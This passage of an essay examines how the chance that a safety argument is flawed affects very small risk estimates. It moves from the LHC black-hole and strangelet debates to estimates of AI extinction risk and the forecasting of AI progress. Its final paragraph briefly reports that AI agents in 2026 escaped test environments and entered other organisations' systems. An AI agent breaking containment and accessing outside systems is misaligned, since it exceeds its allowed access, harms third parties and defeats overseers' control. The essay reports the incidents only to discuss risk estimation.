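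Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement argument. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that natural catastrophes strike less than once in a billion years. They took accelerators to be at least a thousand times less dangerous than nature, so they put the annual risk from them below 10⁻¹².

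Ord and colleagues present this as a flaw found and fixed, while warning that the fix might have flaws too. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), Kent had already argued that it did. He reasoned that a constant danger to existing planets does not make an early planet more likely than a late one to have observers. The inference works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Vacuum decay seems to be such a case, so this objection does not affect the scenario for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed their argument. Kent's other objection still applies to vacuum decay. On the most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten and the bound rises to 10⁻¹⁰.

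### Layers of argument about black holes

The case for the LHC's safety had changed several times by 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN's next report relied on Hawking radiation, which should make small black holes evaporate almost at once. Nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 a leading theorist questioned it. This record is probably a better guide to the reliability of collider safety arguments than hospital drug charts are, though none of the failures revealed an actual danger.

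CERN then commissioned a fuller analysis. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) first give reasons to expect black holes to evaporate, then suppose that they do not. If cosmic rays made stable black holes with an electric charge, matter would slow them down and the Earth or the Sun would have trapped many of them, yet both still exist. A neutral black hole could pass straight through. But a black hole should lose its charge by a quantum process much like the one behind Hawking radiation, so it is hard to see how it could become neutral without also evaporating.

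Most of the paper assumes that this happens anyway. Extra dimensions would make gravity stronger at short distances. If gravity returns to its familiar form within about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to become dangerous. If the stronger gravity reaches beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars. But astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in stars, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

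Ord and colleagues praise this structure because a later argument can still hold if an earlier one fails. How much it helps depends on whether the arguments can fail together. The table uses the one-in-a-billion estimate again and adds a second argument, which also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. As before, the chance of catastrophe if both fail is 1 in 1,000.

| Chance that the second argument fails if the first does | Chance that both fail | Probability of catastrophe |
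|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2 million |
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |

A second argument removes nearly all of the added risk if it is independent of the first. If it fails half the time when the first fails, it only halves the added risk. If both arguments rest on the same mistaken assumption, the second does not reduce the added risk at all.

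By this test, the arguments from evaporation and from loss of charge are not fully independent, because both rely on the quantum theory of black holes. The argument from white dwarfs counts for more because it relies on how gravity attracts matter at distances much larger than the black hole, and on the observed ages of stars. Kent warns, however, that such observational bounds still depend partly on theory, since physicists need it to work out what should have happened to the stars.

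Arguments can also be correlated because of the people who make them. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group came from its own Theory Division, and that one of them, John Ellis, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Colleagues who have the same training and hope for the same answer may overlook the same mistake. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team assess the risk while a rival team tries to prove the danger.

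They also calculate how low the risk must be for the LHC to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means that P(X) must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, which they consider generous, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They find it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

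But their own opening example put P(X|not A) at 1 in 1,000. With that figure, the LHC stays within the limit, at 650 expected deaths. If the chance of a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, it exceeds the limit, at 6,500. They chose the numbers only as an illustration, and the limit leaves out future generations, whose loss they think may matter most. The calculation is a good reason to check further, but it does not show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

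### Objections and the pull of the prior

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an error could also mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and it can rise by far more. When an estimate is close to certainty, the same doubt lowers the probability.

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, explains more fully which way a flaw in a model moves an estimate. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the internal probability, which assumes the model is right. The external probability is the one a person should hold, knowing that the program may have a bug or that somebody may have swapped the candidates' names. Without the model, the chance would be about 50%, called the prior, and only good evidence justifies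 moving far from it. A flaw weakens the evidence and so moves the answer back towards the prior. With a 1% chance that the model is worthless, the incumbent's chance is about 99.5%.

The same reasoning limits safety arguments. Alexander says that an argument someone trusts 99% can reduce the probability of disaster by a factor of at most a hundred, even if its internal probability is 10⁻²⁰. Mangano once mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, which according to Johnson was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if physics allowed dangerous black holes. That is an internal probability, since it assumes the account of the star is correct.

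Lotteries seem to contradict this. Ord and colleagues cite the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people could not correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. Alexander answers that a ticket's tiny chance is already the prior. In a lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion before anyone builds a model. The draw may be rigged, but there is no reason to think it favours Bob over anybody else, so this doubt doesn't change his chance.

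Ord and colleagues give a similar reply to the objection that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made fears about the LHC sound equally absurd by saying there was a minuscule chance that it might make dragons that would eat people. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics were worried about a specific mechanism that physicists themselves had proposed.

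*Probing the Improbable* may also be mistaken. It supposes, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that people should take safety estimates at face value after all. The combined figure is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the original estimate.

*Advancing Certainty* (2010), a post by the pseudonymous writer komponisto, is the most direct dissent. Yudkowsky had said that he could not make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto replies that a probability measures the strength of the evidence, not how confident a tired person feels, and that doubt about a model needs reasons like any other belief. Pointing out that Kelvin was wrong is not enough, because scientists can find his mistake and "debug" their methods, which makes his failure weaker evidence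 against those methods. Komponisto thinks taking an unsupported hypothesis seriously is a greater danger than overconfidence.

It is fair to ask for reasons, but error rates are reasons, and debugging removes only the mistakes that somebody has found. The collider arguments kept failing in new places, first over the speed of the strangelets, then over the selection of observers, and then in the repair to the observer-selection argument. Komponisto's point is stronger against P(X|not A), where it is easy to write down 1 in 1,000 because it sounds cautious.

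Readers of the post confused the two quantities. One argued that a person who makes an error in every 100,000 calculations should never assign a probability below 1 in 100,000. Another answered that bad thinking about a lottery cannot raise a ticket's chance of winning above 1 in 100 million. The formula supports the second reader, because an error rate sets a lower limit on a probability only after it is multiplied by the chance of the event given an error. A third reader wrote that anyone who saw a marble statue wave its hand, which physics makes almost infinitely improbable, should suspect an elaborate prank.

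## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI: where the reasoning applies and where it does not

The collider estimates were so small that almost any doubt about the physicists' reasoning outweighed them. Most published estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence are much larger. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting political events, was 0.38%.

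These figures are connected to Viniar's remark and *Probing the Improbable* by shared logic rather than by citations. That logic affects some estimates far more than others.

### The same doubt, different corrections

The table applies Ord and colleagues' formula to three hypothetical estimates.

| Stated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
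| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 50% | 10.4% |
| 99% | 10% | 20% | about 91% |

The one-in-a-million estimate grows a hundredfold, while the 10% estimate hardly changes. The 99% estimate falls, making survival about nine times as likely. Doubt about an argument therefore weakens near-certainty in either direction but has little effect on estimates in between.

A 1% chance of a flaw is optimistic for a forecast about technology that nobody has built yet. If the argument for a 10% risk is as likely to be flawed as sound, the combined risk could be anything from 5% to 55%, depending on the risk if the argument is flawed, which the formula doesn't supply. But the combined risk can't be lower than 10% times the chance that the argument is sound. To get it below one in a million, someone must give the argument less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being sound.

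The correction is modest for figures in the tournament's range. Suppose a superforecaster who estimates 0.38% allows a 10% chance that their own reasoning is flawed, and would in that case accept the experts' 3%. The combined estimate is then 0.64%.

### How improbable is improbable enough?

Whether anyone can ignore a risk of 1 in 10,000 depends on the stakes. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten humanity.

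One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Someone who was 99% sure of the managers' figure, and otherwise trusted the engineers', should have put the risk at about 1 in 9,000 before the launch. After the explosion, that person should have been only 9% sure that the managers were right.

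Price concludes that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people who want to set aside the risk from AI. Under the formula, someone who claims the risk is below 1 in 10 million, with a 1% chance of being wrong, must also show that the risk would be below 1 in 100,000 if they are wrong.

An obvious objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are big enough, anyone can block any project by describing a sufficiently huge disaster. Price thinks the objection is reasonable and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he says it hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The superforecasters' median is 38,000 times his aviation limit. This is a good reply to somebody who refuses to discuss the subject, but it helps much less in choosing a policy,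 because a risk can be worth investigating even when the benefits of a particular restriction on AI don't outweigh its drawbacks.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* points out that people who dismiss AI risk may be confident that it is negligible, or may think people should ignore it even if it isn't. Price's principle is an argument against ignoring a substantial risk. Anyone who thinks the risk is negligible has to defend a very small probability.

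From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the habit of giving an unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance merely because smaller disasters have happened. It argues that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. It adds that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence. It answers the objection that this reasoning might be wrong much as komponisto did about the collider, by saying that critics should produce contrary evidence or a definite flaw.

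The objection to an automatic 1% is fair, and it applies to the table above, where the 1% risk given a flawed argument is only an assumption. The coin example is weaker, because forty heads have a probability below one in a trillion only if the coins are fair and the tosses independent. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the coins are two-headed, the probability of forty heads is about one in a million. The record of past technologies is also short, and none of those technologies could take over the research that produced it.

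### Is there a model to break?

A fund can check its risk model against results every trading day, so the model's sigma has a testable meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI have no comparable basis. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class", but there is no such class for extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can use physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones that nobody has seen, but they have no theory that would allow a similar estimate for AI.

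That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these estimates have no calibrated sigma to compare events with, so Taleb's test cannot apply to them.

They also argue that track records cannot show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

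This overstates the difficulty, because much of it comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. But nobody has a thousand questions that resemble human extinction by AI. This lack of a reference class is the main obstacle, and the scoring rules add little to it.

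Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a risk estimate should include the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, but they argue that this makes every such estimate a guess, because no model can give the probability that it is itself mistaken. A rough guess was enough for Ord and colleagues to argue against an estimate of one in a billion, but it can't settle whether a risk is 0.38% or 3%.

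The essay concludes from this that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, and that doing so would probably increase the risk. One reader objected that people who cannot estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. That seems right, but the essay's more modest advice, to prefer policies that work across a range of possible risks, still holds.

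In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes separating randomness from ignorance. His example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank, which suggests a 1 in 3 chance of rolling a star. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and as many as four might. He calls these two figures Belief (1/6) and Plausibility (4/6), and the gap between them measures ignorance.

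A 25% risk of catastrophe can likewise mean different things. One expert may have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of it pointing to catastrophe and 75% against. Another may have almost no evidence, say 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.3% against, and be ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. The ratio is the same, so both might answer "25%". Similarly, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An estimate like that contains almost nothing that a surprising event could refute.

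Sometimes people don't know what to assign probabilities to. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model in which humanity is destroyed only if four defences fail: a technical limit on AI, a ban, AI with harmless goals, and human oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 6.25%. Adding a catch-all for defences nobody has thought of, also with a 50% chance of failing, halves the risk to 3.125%. If the catch-all is instead treated as four separate defences, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%, a sixteenth of the original estimate, without any new evidence about AI.

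The estimate can also rise. Grossi notes that people may need well-behaved AI to oversee other AI, so oversight is more likely to fail if AI has harmful goals. Allowing for this raises the original 6.25% to 9.375%. (He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) Defences can also interfere with one another. A ban that eventually fails might leave people with outdated methods for controlling AI.

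The chance of catastrophe if an argument is flawed has the same weakness, because "flawed" is a catch-all for everything the argument missed. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think this problem is especially severe for advanced AI, because nobody can list all the possible harms. They suggest that some teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. This can reduce the number of harms left in the catch-all, but some will remain.

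Estimates for the most worrying threats are also probably too high. The largest of many uncertain estimates tends to have a large upward error, a problem statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Suppose that 100 threats each carry a true risk of one in a million, and that a typical error is a factor of 100 in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about 80,000 times too high, so a one-in-a-million threat will appear to carry a risk of about 8%. The highest estimate is also more likely to be for a speculative threat than a well-studied one, because estimates for speculative threats have larger errors.

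AI often comes near the top of such rankings, so the objection is relevant, but the example may overstate its size. The example assumes that all the threats are equally dangerous, so the ranking reflects only errors in the estimates. If real risks differ by more than the errors do, the top threat probably ranks first because it really is more dangerous. If typical errors are a factor of 10 instead of 100, the exaggeration in the example falls to about 300 times. Someone who gives the 8% estimate only a 10% chance of being sound should still put the risk at 0.8% or more.

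### When AI progress beat the forecasts

People can score forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to results at least as good as those AI achieved.

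| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY, reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A result with a probability of 2.3% is about a 2-sigma surprise, and one with a probability of 8.6% is about a 1.4-sigma surprise. As with the hedge funds, the strength of the evidence against a forecast depends on how well rival forecasts did. Someone who found the two groups equally credible before the Olympiad result should now give the superforecasters' view a probability of about 21%. If the rival is instead a more optimistic view that gave the result a 50% chance, someone who began 90% sure of the superforecasters' view should drop to 29%, while someone who began 99% sure should still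 be 82% sure. After a 25-sigma loss, however, no reasonable level of initial confidence in the normal distribution would justify still believing it.

The four results are not independent, because faster progress in AI would raise all four scores together. Multiplying their probabilities therefore repeats the mistake of squaring the probability of a terrible trading day. For the superforecasters, multiplying gives about 1 in 32,000, a 4-sigma surprise, and cuts their share of the credibility from half to 1.5%. If the scores moved in perfect step, the four results would be no more surprising than the Olympiad result alone. The right answer is somewhere between these two, so the results count substantially against the superforecasters' view of AI progress but do not rule it out.

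A larger surprise came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day. A year earlier, 21 forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution in December 2059. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the site's forecast was around 2035 just before the announcement.

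Even so, a date of 2035 left some chance of a proof in 2026. If a proof were equally likely in any year, a median nine years away would give any 40-day period a chance of about 0.8%, which corresponds to a 2.4-sigma event. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters leave old predictions in place, so the site's date was probably later than they expected. He also mentions that Claude forecast a 0.05% chance for a 40-day period, which would make the proof a 3.3-sigma event. He thinks the worst mistake in that forecast was failing to treat the question itself as a hint that somebody might already have a proof.

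Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If so, there is less reason to suspect that people chose it afterwards because the result was so striking, like an analyst who searches thousands of price series for one bad day.

The wording of a question can also make a forecast look worse than it was. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland discusses the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem such as the Riemann hypothesis by 2030. Both experts and superforecasters gave a median of about 20%. But the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, which is at least two years after the solution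 is published. Some of the forecasts may therefore have been low because of the institute's rules.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over 18 months, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked a well-known scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

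None of this directly shows that estimates of extinction risk are too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their views on long-term risks. Faster progress does give people reason to raise a low estimate if it depended on powerful AI being far off, but less reason if they already expect powerful AI soon and think it will be safe.

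### "Very low" risks and escaped agents

AI developers also make statements about risk, sometimes only in words. If a company calls the danger from a new model "very low", readers cannot tell how much the company's chance of error matters. If "very low" means one in a million, a 1% chance that the company's tests missed something important could easily account for almost all of the risk, as in the first row of the table of hypothetical risks. If it means 1%, the same doubt matters much less, because even with a 50% risk if the tests failed, the total would be only about 1.5%. A useful report would therefore give at least a rough range for the risk, the developer's estimate of the chance that its evaluation is wrong, and what would follow if it were.

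The same information would help people interpret accidents. In 2026, AI agents in several companies' tests escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Whether this was evidence of a broken risk model depends on what anybody had predicted. Suppose a developer had put the chance of such an escape at 1 in 10,000 and a critic had put it at 1 in 10. Someone who began 99% sure the developer was right should end up only 9% sure, as with Challenger. If nobody had called an escape very unlikely, the incidents would not discredit any such estimate, but they would still undermine any safety argument that relied on those environments to contain the agents.
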